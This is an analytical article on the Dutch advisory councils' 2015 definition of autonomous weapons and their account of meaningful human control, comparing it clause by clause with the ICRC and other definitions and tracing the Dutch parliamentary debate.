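# The Dutch advisory councils' definition of autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

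## The two Dutch advisory councils and the question they were asked

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself once people have deployed it. An early example is a German torpedo from the Second World War that ran for 400 metres, switched on a set of microphones and steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Engineers can now leave far more of the choice of targets to machines, and since about 2013 governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over how much of that choice people must keep.

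The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV, from its Dutch name) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) have done much of the Dutch thinking on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), they defined an autonomous weapon and argued that people must keep "meaningful human control" over every such weapon, which means control informed and effective enough for people to apply the law to the weapon's use and to answer for it. The government adopted their definition of an autonomous weapon in 2016. In a second report, also titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), they revised their categories and called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

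### What the councils are and what their advice is worth

The AIV advises the government and both houses of parliament on foreign policy in the broad sense. Parliament set it up through the *Wet op de Adviesraad internationale vraagstukken* (1998). It has a chair and eight members, who together lead four permanent committees. The committees, which may include outside experts, draft the reports, but only the council can issue advice.

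A second short act in the Staatsblad (1998) gave the CAVV a narrower task, advising the same government and parliament on international law. The CAVV says it advises on how to interpret existing law and where the law needs to develop. The Crown appoints its members by royal decree, on the foreign minister's proposal, for their expertise in the field.

Ministers expected from the start that the two councils' work would overlap. In the Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting* (1997), the explanatory note to the bill that created the AIV, they conceded that policy and the development of law cannot always be sharply separated, and they allowed anyone seeking advice to ask both bodies for a joint report. Autonomous weapons are a fair example of the overlap. The CAVV can advise on whether such a weapon is lawful, while the AIV is the natural body to ask whether the Dutch forces should want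 one or what Dutch diplomats should argue for in Geneva.

Neither council's advice is binding. The Advisory Bodies Framework Act sets the rules, and the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch senate) reproduces two of its articles in *Kaderwet adviescolleges*. The councils may give advice unasked. When a minister has asked for advice on policy, he must give both houses his view of it within three months or explain why he needs longer, but the two articles do not oblige him to agree. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011), the foreign minister of the day explained that ministers usually attach their request to the report, so parliament sees the question, the advice and the reply. He added that he valued the CAVV's advice but that it usually did not arrive quickly.

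When people write that the Dutch government "adopted" the councils' definition, they mean that the cabinet endorsed it in a letter to parliament. In that letter, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, the foreign and defence ministers, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), quoted each of the councils' recommendations and gave the cabinet's view on it. Such a letter settles government policy, but it is not a statute, and a later cabinet can write a different one. The duty to reply still gives the advice some force, because a minister who disagrees has to tell parliament so in writing.

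### The debate of 2013 to 2015

The councils took up the subject two years into an international debate. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, published a report on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. Heyns believed that weapons which select and attack people on their own violate human dignity. He asked states to halt the testing, production, transfer, acquisition and use of such weapons until they had agreed on an international framework for them. That same year, a group of non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate, presented the campaigners' case at a parliamentary briefing in London, where she spoke of "a moral and ethical line" that nobody should ever cross. The Dutch writers Struijk and Ekelhof (2013) repeated her words with approval in *Killer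 robots*.

That autumn, during the Dutch parliament's debate on the defence budget, the GreenLeft member Van Ojik (2013) asked the government in *Motie van het lid Van Ojik* to act on Heyns's call for a moratorium. The defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, responded to Heyns's call on 26 November in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2013). She wrote that the armed forces were not working on lethal autonomous robots and had no plans to. She understood the concern and thought it an open question whether anyone could use such systems within the law, though she pointed out that Heyns himself did not exclude this for some of them, mainly defensive ones. She added that existing law applied to them in full. She gave no direct answer on the moratorium, but said that robot weapons are hard to regulate because the line between military and civilian technology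 is often blurred, and that the debate still lacked clear definitions.

The talks then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and April 2015. The experts did not even agree on what an autonomous weapon is. They seemed to be converging on the phrase "meaningful human control" to distinguish acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, but each delegation could interpret it largely as it liked.

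### The request of 7 April 2015

This was the position when Hennis-Plasschaert and the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, wrote to the chairs of the AIV and the CAVV. Fully autonomous weapons with artificial intelligence did not yet exist, they wrote, but the prospect was no longer fanciful. They asked five questions, here in shortened form:

1. What part can autonomous weapons, and autonomous functions within other weapons, play in military action now and in the future?
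2. Will autonomous and fully autonomous weapons change the way people account for the use of force, given the ethical issues, and can "meaningful human control" or some other concept help?
3. The CAVV had already advised that the same legal framework covers every weapon, autonomous or not. Does the new debate give it reason to add to that advice or change it?
4. What do the councils think of Heyns's call for a moratorium?
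5. How can the Netherlands best contribute to the international debate?

The earlier advice mentioned in the third question came from a July 2013 CAVV report on armed drones. That report had followed the same process of request, advice and reply. Timmermans and Hennis-Plasschaert (2013) called it a valuable contribution in *Kabinetsreactie op advies nr. 23 van de Commissie van advies*.

The councils provided a definition, although none of the five questions called for one, because they believed nobody could discuss the subject clearly without it. The definition became the best-known part of their work.

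In the original letter, the Dutch government's *Adviesaanvraag over autonome wapensystemen* (2015), the ministers asked about "betekenisvolle menselijke *interventie*", meaningful human intervention. The English version has "meaningful human control", and the councils also used "controle" in their Dutch title. "Intervention" suggests that someone can step in while an attack is under way, whereas "control" can also include decisions people make beforehand. The ministers may not have intended this distinction, but much of the later dispute over the Dutch position is about whether those earlier decisions are enough.

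### Who wrote the report

A joint committee of eight, four from each body, did the work. Its chair was Marcel Urlings of the AIV, a retired lieutenant-general. The four CAVV members were all professors, including Terry Gill and the CAVV's chair, Wouter Werner. Cees Homan, a retired major general, served as corresponding adviser, and officials from both ministries acted as liaison officers.

The committee consulted four outside experts. Three were researchers: an ethicist of technology from Delft, a specialist in sensor systems from the research organisation TNO, and a professor of cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence from Tilburg. The fourth was Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organisation PAX. She co-wrote the 2013 article that quoted Williams, under the spelling Struijk, with Merel Ekelhof, who attended the meetings as an observer while working on a doctorate. The campaigners'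 views were therefore represented, although the councils went on to advise against a moratorium.

The AIV and CAVV looked mainly ten years ahead, and only briefly beyond that, because the technology was changing fast and the international debate was still very active. Many of their judgements about what machines can and cannot do are limited to that period, which ended in October 2025. They also advised the government to check after five years whether the report was still relevant.

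### The weapons and the law the councils started from

Any modern weapon does some things by itself. To decide which of them matter, the councils borrowed the notion of *critical functions*, which are selecting a target and attacking it, from the International Committee of the Red Cross and the UN's disarmament research institute. Refuelling is not a critical function, so an aircraft that could do nothing without human help except refuel in mid-air would not be an autonomous weapon.

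The Dutch forces already had two systems that could perform both critical functions. Goalkeeper defends ships at close range against incoming missiles, and Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system. Both can find and engage targets independently, and their operators decide how much to automate. Operators automate more when the threat is greater and there is less time to react, because a crew that had to approve every shot at an incoming missile would often be too late. With so little time, an operator may also fail to prevent a first mistaken shot, but he can shut the system down after it. The councils did not count Goalkeeper or Patriot as autonomous weapons because people can still intervene.

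The most relevant law here is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules come up repeatedly.

*Distinction* means attackers may aim only at military targets, which include enemy fighters and objects that serve a military purpose. A man firing a gun into the air at a wedding is a civilian, but he may produce much the same sensor reading as a man firing at soldiers. Nobody may attack a person or an object if there is serious doubt about whether it is a military target.

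*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. Suppose an enemy radar vehicle stands next to an inhabited block of flats. The vehicle is a military target, but a commander may not destroy it if the expected harm to the residents would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The standard is that of a reasonable commander who weighs the two in good faith, using the information he has at the time. Besides estimating the likely casualties, someone has to judge what the advantage is worth in the circumstances.

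*Precaution* is the duty to take care before and during an attack. The attacker must verify the target, choose the weapon and timing with civilians in mind, and warn them where possible. A commander who plans to bomb an arms factory might do it at night, when the day shift has gone home. If a convoy of refugees then stops at the gate and the likely harm becomes excessive, the commander must suspend or cancel the attack.

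These rules apply to each attack. Humanitarian law also bans some weapons altogether, and the councils named three grounds for a ban. Attackers may be unable to direct the weapon at military targets alone, as with bacteria that spread to civilians. The weapon may cause unnecessary suffering, as bullets that explode inside the body do. The third ground is that attackers may be unable to control the weapon's effects, as when a computer virus meant for an army's communications also disables the ambulance service's.

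Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law permits it, a check known as an *article 36 review*. The Netherlands set up a committee for these reviews in 1978 and re-established it in 2007. Its members come from the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence, and they advise the defence minister on all non-nuclear weapons and munitions and on methods of warfare. They may consult outsiders, such as the arms industry and non-governmental organisations. A commander can still unlawfully use a weapon that has passed its review, so each attack requires a separate judgement.

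### Chronology

Both government replies took longer than the three months set in the Framework Act. The first came a little over four months after the first report went to parliament, and the second came more than six months after the date of the second report.

- **October 2015.** The AIV adopts the first report on 2 October and the CAVV on 12 October. On 30 October Koenders (2015), in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, sends it to parliament.
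- **4 March 2016.** Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert give the cabinet's response and endorse the definition.
- **30 June 2020.** The government asks for an update. The request, which the AIV published as *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems*, gives as reasons the rapid advance of robotics and artificial intelligence and new insights from the international talks.
- **3 December 2021.** The AIV and CAVV publish the second report, shortly before a five-yearly review conference of the CCW.
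- **17 June 2022.** The cabinet replies in the Dutch government's *Goverment response to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022).

A third report may follow. The AIV's *Werkprogramma 2026-2028* lists "algorithmic warfare", including autonomous weapons, among possible new subjects. Koenders, who signed the 2015 request as foreign minister, wrote the foreword.

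## The 2015 definition, clause by clause

In 2015, the advisory councils AIV and CAVV defined an autonomous weapon as one that people decide to deploy, that then finds and attacks targets of a preset kind by itself, and whose attack people can no longer stop. Their report gives this definition in one sentence in the first chapter and repeats it, slightly reworded, in the conclusions. The definition has five conditions, and a weapon must meet all of them.

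### The five conditions

The weapon must operate "without human intervention". This applies only to the *narrow loop*, the steps in which the weapon selects a particular target and attacks it. People still shape the attack by deciding before launch what type of target the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. The councils denied that such a weapon makes any decisions, since it only applies human-written rules to the signals from its sensors.

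The weapon must also be one that "selects and engages targets", so it has to perform both critical functions. A missile that steers itself towards a tank that a gunner has picked performs only the second. The councils also count "target selection" among the jobs of human planners, but planners select a type of target, such as air-defence radars. In the definition, "selects" refers to the later step in which the weapon picks one radar among those it finds.

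The targets must be ones "matching certain predefined criteria". The operator knows that the weapon will look for tanks, for example, but not which tank it will attack. The councils' other examples are enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. The councils set no limit on how broad the criteria may be. They described such weapons as confined to a certain area and time, but left those limits out of the definition. A weapon programmed to attack any vehicle, anywhere, for a month would therefore meet this condition just as well as one programmed to attack only a single model of radar for an hour.

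All this happens "following a human decision to deploy the weapon". That decision is part of the *wider loop*, the whole targeting process from setting objectives to assessing results. A rifleman makes the final decision to use force just before he fires, but with an autonomous weapon, the commander makes it when he deploys and activates the weapon, before anyone knows which individual targets it will hit. This condition is odd because it is not a feature of the hardware.

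Finally, people deploy the weapon knowing that "an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". Most of the difficulties with the definition come from this condition. It rules out only stopping by humans, so a weapon with a fail-safe, a mechanism that automatically switches it off when it malfunctions, can still be autonomous in the 2015 sense. The councils suggested fitting autonomous weapons with fail-safes.

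### The English wordings and the Dutch original

In the first chapter of the English translation, the weapon "engages" targets that match "criteria", while in the conclusions it "attacks" targets that match "characteristics". The difference doesn't matter, because the translators introduced it. The Dutch original, *Autonome wapensystemen* (Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken (AIV), 2015), has "aanvalt" (attacks) and "kenmerken" (characteristics) in both places.

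The Dutch text also varies. In the first chapter, the weapon selects and attacks targets "zelfstandig" (independently). The conclusions instead use "zonder menselijke tussenkomst" (without human intervention) and refer to one target rather than several. These differences look accidental too. The first chapter's wording became the standard. The ministers quoted it in Dutch to parliament in 2016, and *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) reproduces the English version from a paper that the Netherlands submitted to the CCW in 2017.

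The English differs from the Dutch in two places that could matter. Where the English has "predefined", the Dutch has "voorgeprogrammeerde" (pre-programmed), which makes it plainer that someone has put the criteria into the weapon's software. In the English, the human also decides "on the understanding that" the attack will be unstoppable, while the Dutch has only "waarbij een mens niet meer kan ingrijpen", meaning that a person can no longer step in. The Dutch condition therefore concerns whether a person can actually intervene, while the English one concerns what people believed when they deployed the weapon. The two conditions usually give the same result, but they differ when an enemy jams a radio link, as a later case illustrates.

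### In, on and out of the loop

The councils built their definition on a classification that Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz had set out earlier in 2015 for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The classification depends on where people stand in relation to the "loop", the process of deciding what to attack and attacking it.

When a human is *in the loop*, a person selects the target and the weapon attacks it. Armed forces have used such guided munitions for decades, and the councils called them semi-autonomous weapons. When a human is *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks individual targets, but people know what type of target it will attack and can intervene. When a human is *out of the loop*, the weapon also selects and attacks targets, but people cannot intervene once they have activated it.

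Only weapons with a human out of the loop meet the 2015 definition. A weapon with a human in the loop fails the condition about selecting targets, and one with a human on the loop fails the condition that nobody can stop the attack.

The councils were not entirely consistent about these categories. They wrote that weapons with a human in the loop may attack "specific types of targets" that a human has selected. Read literally, this would include a weapon that searches for any radar of a certain type, which they clearly meant to classify as out of the loop. They presumably had in mind a known group of targets, such as a column of tanks that a pilot has already seen.

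The councils also called weapons with a human on the loop "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", but adopted a definition of autonomous weapons that excludes them. The label matches one in the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote and which expressly includes weapons that operators can override. In a footnote, the councils listed the department among the bodies whose definitions theirs reflects, but the two definitions differ on this point.

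### The separate class of fully autonomous weapons

The councils used a separate term, *fully autonomous weapon*, for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by rules it has learned or made itself, with no human involvement. They described humans in this case as "beyond the wider loop", a phrase they took from an article by Sean Welsh. Such a weapon would run the entire targeting process, including choosing the military objective at the start and deciding when and where to deploy itself.

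Despite its name, a fully autonomous weapon falls outside the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody has predefined its targets or decided to deploy it. The councils thought it unlikely that anyone would deliberately develop one within the next few decades, and they could not see why a state would want to. They were more worried that weapons might gradually become so complex that people would lose part or nearly all of their control without choosing to give it up.

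The definitions of autonomous and fully autonomous weapons leave a gap between the two classes. Suppose a commander sends out a drone that goes on learning in flight and begins to attack a kind of vehicle that nobody programmed it to attack. Its targets are not predefined, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the 2015 sense. Whether it is a fully autonomous weapon depends on which passage of the report is applied. In their conclusions, AIV and CAVV treated a weapon as fully autonomous if it can learn, make its own rules of conduct and adapt to its surroundings, and the drone does all of that. But they also wrote that fully autonomous weapons would carry out the whole targeting process, and this drone does not, because a commander sent it out. The gap is awkward because a drone that learns is a much more realistic prospect than a machine that sets its own war aims.

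A milder case is software that learned to recognise tanks from thousands of pictures and that engineers stopped changing before launch. Nobody wrote down the features it uses, but people chose tanks as the target and could test the finished software, so it seems fair to call its criteria predefined.

### The definition applied to actual weapons

Some of the weapons the councils named are easy to classify under the 2015 definition. The Tomahawk cruise missile is semi-autonomous because people select its target, and they can give the latest version a new target in flight. A "fire-and-forget" missile is also semi-autonomous. Nobody can redirect it after launch, so it meets the condition that humans cannot stop the attack, but it does not select its own targets. A rifle is not autonomous for the same reason, even though nobody can stop its bullet.

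Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radar installations, meets all five conditions. It flies a search pattern over an area its operators have designated and attacks an enemy radar there if the radar fits its programmed criteria. The operators know the type of target, the area and the length of the search, but not which radar Harpy will attack or whether it will find one. Harpy was the councils' main example of an autonomous weapon already in service.

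Goalkeeper and Patriot, with a human on the loop, meet every condition except the last.

The SGR-A1 is harder to classify. This South Korean sentry gun looks for intruders in the Demilitarised Zone between the two Koreas. The councils discussed Goalkeeper and Patriot as defences against missiles, but the SGR-A1 can kill people. According to the councils, it can distinguish a human from an animal and holds its fire when an intruder raises his arms in surrender. It has one mode in which humans keep full control over the use of force and another that is fully automatic. The English report calls the human-controlled mode "frequently used", whereas the Dutch text from the Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken uses "doorgaans gebruikte", which is closer to "normally used".

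The councils listed the SGR-A1 among systems that have autonomous functions but are not autonomous weapons. This classification is plainly right for the human-controlled mode, but for the automatic mode it depends on whether a guard is watching and can switch the gun off, which the councils' description does not specify. If nobody could switch it off, the gun would meet all five conditions, and a soldier could turn it into an autonomous weapon by changing a setting.

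Brimstone, an air-launched anti-tank missile, is another borderline case. The councils wrote that it shares "most of these characteristics" with weapons that leave humans out of the loop, but didn't say which ones it lacks. Under their definition, whether a missile of this type counts as autonomous should depend at least as much on how a crew uses it as on the missile itself. A pilot who picks out a particular tank and fires at it has selected the target, but if he fires into an area where he expects tanks and leaves the missile to find one, the missile selects the target.

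### Does it matter whether people can stop the attack?

The councils themselves say a Goalkeeper operator may be too slow to prevent a mistaken first shot. He may be hardly more able to stop that shot than a crew is to stop a Harpy it has already launched. Yet of the two, only Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the definition.

Being able to stop a weapon late is still useful, because a software fault can cause the same mistake repeatedly and an off switch limits the damage. A weapon like Harpy destroys itself when it hits its target, so someone would have to call off the attack earlier, after the drone had found a radar and before it struck.

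There is also a legal reason to care whether a weapon can be stopped after launch. The duty of precaution requires a commander to call off an attack that has become excessive. If nobody can stop the weapon, he cannot do this, so he has to foresee before launch what might change. This seems the best argument for the clause, because the clause covers the weapons for which commanders must take every precaution in advance.

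But the clause turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. An operator may have anywhere from half a second to half an hour to intervene, and he may or may not have a clear picture of the target. The councils thought Goalkeeper fairly safe mainly because it sits on a ship, deals with very specific threats and works in surroundings where little else could go wrong, all of which would be true even if the off switch were broken.

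The councils gave a reason for not giving an abort button too much importance. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, had argued that there must always be a means of quickly suspending or aborting an attack. AIV and CAVV replied that people have used weapons without perfect, up-to-date knowledge of the target since the catapult, and that only modern weapons have allowed anyone to call off an attack. The reply is fair, but it makes the definition's last clause look stranger, because if most weapons in history were unstoppable once in the air, being unstoppable is hardly new to autonomous ones. Autonomous weapons are new because nobody can stop them and nobody knows which target they will hit, whereas a catapult crew at least knew what it was aiming at.

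Two hypothetical cases, not taken from the councils' report, test the clause further. In the first, a manufacturer adds a radio link to a weapon like Harpy so its crew can call off an attack until the last few seconds. The weapon still searches the same area and selects its target radar by the same criteria. Under the 2015 definition it is no longer autonomous, because a human can stop the attack.

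How much the link helps depends on what the crew can see. If the drone sends back a picture of the radar and its surroundings, the crew may notice that the radar stands next to a school and abort the attack, but if the crew sees nothing, it has no basis for aborting. The councils recognised this problem in their discussion of human control, where they said that pressing a button when it lights up, with no other information, is not meaningful control. The definition doesn't make this distinction, so an abort button takes a weapon out of the class even if the crew has no information to help it decide when to use it.

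In the second case, the same weapon takes off with a working link, but the enemy jams it, and from then on nobody can stop the attack. Under the Dutch wording, the weapon has presumably become autonomous in mid-flight, because a person can no longer step in. But under the English wording, it depends on what the commander understood when he deployed the weapon. It is still not autonomous if he counted on the link, but it was autonomous from the start if he expected the jamming.

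Neither answer is much use to the lawyers who conduct an article 36 review, because they have to judge the weapon before anyone has launched or jammed it. They would do better to find out what it does when it loses contact. A drone that flies home is a very different weapon from one that keeps searching. Jamming is a realistic concern, since one advantage the councils saw in autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communication is difficult or impossible.

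A manufacturer could take a weapon outside the definition by adding a radio link, but the councils wanted meaningful human control over all weapons, so that requirement would still apply to the weapon's users. The exact boundary would matter much more if a ban depended on it, but the councils did not propose one in 2015.

### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published its own definition in April 2016. It covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", which the ICRC explains as a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. The definition sets no conditions about predefined criteria, a human decision to deploy the weapon, or whether anyone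 can stop it.

On 30 May 2016, the ministers told parliament that this definition was comparable ("vergelijkbaar") to the councils'. Members of GreenLeft had asked whether the cabinet recognised that its definition covered a large degree of autonomy, larger than the ICRC advised. The ministers' written answers, which appear in the *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, quote both definitions in full.

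That is true of the core of the two definitions. Both concern the critical functions, and both require the weapon to perform them without human intervention. But the councils added conditions to much the same core, so every weapon that is autonomous in the 2015 sense is also autonomous for the ICRC, while the ICRC's definition covers others as well. It includes Goalkeeper and Patriot, at least when they are in automatic mode, and the invented drone with the abort link, whether or not the link works. It also includes the fully autonomous weapons that the councils put in a separate class.

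So the Dutch definition is much narrower, excluding both weapons that people can still stop and weapons that people no longer control at all. The comparison did not really answer GreenLeft's question. The party's members were worried about how much autonomy the cabinet would accept, and comparing definitions does not show how much is acceptable. The ministers then discussed the ICRC's doubt about whether control before launch is enough, which is closer to what GreenLeft had asked.

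The ministers showed a similar confusion in their reply to the party D66, whose members had asked whether people should always be able to intervene while an autonomous weapon is in use. The ministers answered no, and gave as a reason that their definition assumes people can no longer intervene. They added that humans in the wider loop remain responsible. But the definition only describes a kind of weapon, so whether anyone should use such a weapon needs a separate argument.

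### Why the definition covers existing weapons

Labour members had remarked that some weapons already select their targets partly by automation. The ministers agreed that the definition covered existing weapons and called this "een bewuste keuze", a deliberate choice, according to the Tweede Kamer. They explained that studying how people control today's weapons helps clarify what control over future weapons requires. They also described the councils' text as a working definition and acknowledged that it might not be final.

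This is a good reason, and the ICRC gave much the same one for its own definition. It argued that a definition covering some existing weapons lets people examine what makes those weapons legally and ethically acceptable. But this argument suits the ICRC's definition better than the Dutch one. The last clause of the Dutch definition excludes Goalkeeper and Patriot, the systems Dutch crews knew from experience, and leaves only Harpy and a few similar weapons.

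The ministers also seem to have noticed the lack of examples. The Socialist Party asked them to name autonomous weapons, on the market or in development, that were under sufficient human control. They objected that control depends on how people use a weapon and is not built into it, then mentioned Patriot and Goalkeeper, which can operate "zeer autonoom" (very autonomously) under their operators' supervision. Because of this supervision, neither weapon meets the definition.

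AIV and CAVV had described the purpose of a definition differently. They wrote in their conclusions that any workable definition must clearly distinguish existing weapons with autonomous functions from future autonomous weapons. Theirs nearly does so, with Harpy as the main exception. The ministers presented this as a deliberate choice, but it looks more like an exception the councils were prepared to accept.

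### How scholars have received it

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions that states and international organisations put forward between 2012 and 2020, including the Dutch one. They found that the definitions focus on different things, which makes it hard for states to agree on what to regulate. The British definition covers only systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no machine did at the time. France stated that the weapons it was defining did not exist. A government with such a definition can renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it has or plans to build.

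The Dutch definition does not have this fault, since Harpy meets it. China also included unstoppability in its definition, listing it in 2018 as one of five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The other four were lethality, the absence of human control throughout the task, indiscriminate effect and the ability to evolve. Together, the five make the Chinese definition far narrower than the Dutch one. It excludes Harpy, for example, because Harpy looks for radars rather than attacking regardless of target.

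Two of Taddeo and Blanchard's general criticisms do apply to the Dutch text. They argue that a definition should mention a weapon's capacity to adapt, because a system that changes its own behaviour is harder to predict and to review. Only the French and Chinese definitions do so. The Dutch councils dealt with learning under fully autonomous weapons instead, which left the gap over the learning drone. Taddeo and Blanchard also object that none of the twelve definitions specifies which steps of the task people hand over to the machine. They cite Heather Roff's objection that "select" in the American definition may or may not include detecting the target. The same objection applies to "selects" in the Dutch definition.

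They then propose their own definition, which they call value-neutral because it leaves open which weapons are acceptable. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment, without another agent directly intervening. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment, such as the values of all the weights in a neural network. The agent may also be able to change its *transition rules*, the rules by which it moves from one state to another, and this is what they mean by adapting. Its users deploy it to exert physical force, and it can "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent's intervention.

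Taddeo and Blanchard leave human control out of their definition, so an autonomous weapon can operate with a human in, on or out of the loop. They separate autonomy from control because a weapon may work entirely by itself and still be under some form of human control, and because the hard question is how much control people ought to keep. The councils would have agreed with most of this, since they argued at length that autonomous weapons can be under meaningful human control. But the last clause of the councils' definition requires that people lack one form of control, the power to interrupt.

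The table applies the three definitions to some of the weapons discussed so far, and to an anti-tank mine. The classifications are inferences from the definitions' wording. The councils, the ICRC, and Taddeo and Blanchard did not all discuss each weapon.

| Weapon | AIV and CAVV, 2015 | ICRC, 2016 | Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | No | No | Possibly, if attacking by itself is enough |
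| Goalkeeper in automatic mode | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harpy-type drone with an abort link | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fully autonomous weapon (2015 sense) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-tank mine | Arguably | Arguably | No |

A landmine fits the Dutch definition surprisingly well. People decide to lay it, it detonates by itself under anything heavy enough, and nobody can stop it. The only way to exclude it is to argue that reacting to weight is not selecting a target. Taddeo and Blanchard explicitly exclude landmines because they simply react to a trigger and pursue no goal.

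Ilse Verdiesen, who wrote her doctoral thesis at Delft on responsibility for autonomous weapons, considered their definition but kept the Dutch one. She called theirs a valuable addition to the debate, but it leaves out the predefined criteria and the human decision to deploy, both of which she thought essential for responsible use from a military perspective. She also liked that the Dutch definition connects with the military targeting process.

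Verdiesen's two reasons make sense for an army that wants to use autonomous weapons properly, but they are less persuasive as reasons for a general definition. If responsible use is part of what makes something an autonomous weapon, then a weapon without predefined criteria, which is surely more dangerous, is not an autonomous weapon, and a rule about autonomous weapons would not apply to it. The councils avoided the worst of this problem by putting fully autonomous weapons in a separate class. Neither reason supports the clause about unstoppable attacks.

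Koniar (2024), in *O definícii autonómnych zbraňových systémov*, distinguishes definitions based on the relation between human and machine from those based on the complexity of the machine's decision-making, and argues that neither kind can serve as a basis for regulation. The Dutch definition belongs mainly to the first kind. The jammed drone and the sentry gun with two modes partly support his argument, because it is hard to ban an object whose classification can change while it is in use. Such changes are less of a problem for rules about how people may use a weapon, and most of the councils' report is about use.

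## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews.

### How the councils came to the concept

In April 2013 Article 36 criticised British policy in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. A minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and considered this legal if the system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. Article 36 wanted the government to specify what it meant by control. Someone always sets some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission, but the organisation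 thought this plainly insufficient.

It named three requirements. Planners and operators need adequate information about the target area, the reason for attacking a particular object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may involve several objects, but control is no longer meaningful if the weapon goes on to make further attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

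Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, point to an earlier use of the phrase in an article on robotic warfare from 2001–2002, but they credit Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. The idea caught on quickly. At the first CCW expert meeting, in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*.

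Article 36 campaigned for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a UNIDIR paper that the Dutch government helped to fund, notes that others dropped the last three words. Without them, the phrase leaves open whether people must control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. AIV and CAVV knew that Article 36 was concerned with individual attacks, but they applied the phrase to the whole targeting process, which gave it a much more permissive meaning.

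The councils took up the concept of meaningful human control partly because the ministers had asked about it. People on both sides of the debate also accepted that the public would not tolerate autonomous weapons without some human control. Such control allows legal and ethical considerations to inform decisions about force, and the councils believed that nobody can hold a person responsible for a weapon that no person controls. Experts at the CCW also already seemed to be converging on the phrase.

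It was less clear whether the concept adds anything to the law. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) distinguished two views without choosing between them. In the first, meaningful human control is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. In the second, it is a separate requirement, and a weapon that fails it should be illegal even if people could use it while complying with every other rule. The councils chose the first view and saw no need for a new legal norm.

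### The operator and the lit button

The councils' simplest example of control that is not meaningful is an operator who presses a button when it lights up and knows nothing more. Earlier writers had used similar examples, and Article 36 (2015) also called for more than having a person press a button when a computer prompts them to.

The weapon fires only if the operator presses the button. But he has no basis for refusing when the button lights up, so he would press it even if the target were a school bus.

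A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and he may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre nevertheless count him as in control, and the councils agree that his instruments can give him enough information for a lawful decision. He uses this information, together with what he knows about his missile and the situation, to judge whether he should fire.

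That difference is real, but there can be cases in between. Suppose the pilot's screen shows only a red symbol marked "hostile", and he has never known the label to be wrong. He could refuse to fire, but in practice he may fire whenever the label appears. Whether he has meaningful control then depends on how well he understands the system that produced the label.

### The three components

For a positive account the councils turned to Horowitz and Scharre, whose three components they endorsed with small changes. In the councils' version, meaningful human control requires at least that:

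1. people make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
2. they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the use of force is lawful;
3. engineers design the weapon and test it in a realistic operational environment, and the armed forces train people properly, so that they deploy it judiciously.

The first component is mostly about the commander. His decision must not be arbitrary, and he must base it on the necessary and relevant information, though he need not gather it himself and will rarely have all of it. Before using an autonomous weapon, he must also work out whether everything it may do in that situation will be lawful.

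The second component is what he needs to know. He must be satisfied that the weapon will attack military targets and that the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. The councils thought soldiers observing in the field would be an important help with this. He must know how reliable the weapon is in this situation, what its technical limits are and which surroundings suit it. He must also know whether there are civilians or civilian objects in the area and how the weapon might affect them. The councils said this requires more detailed knowledge than other weapons do.

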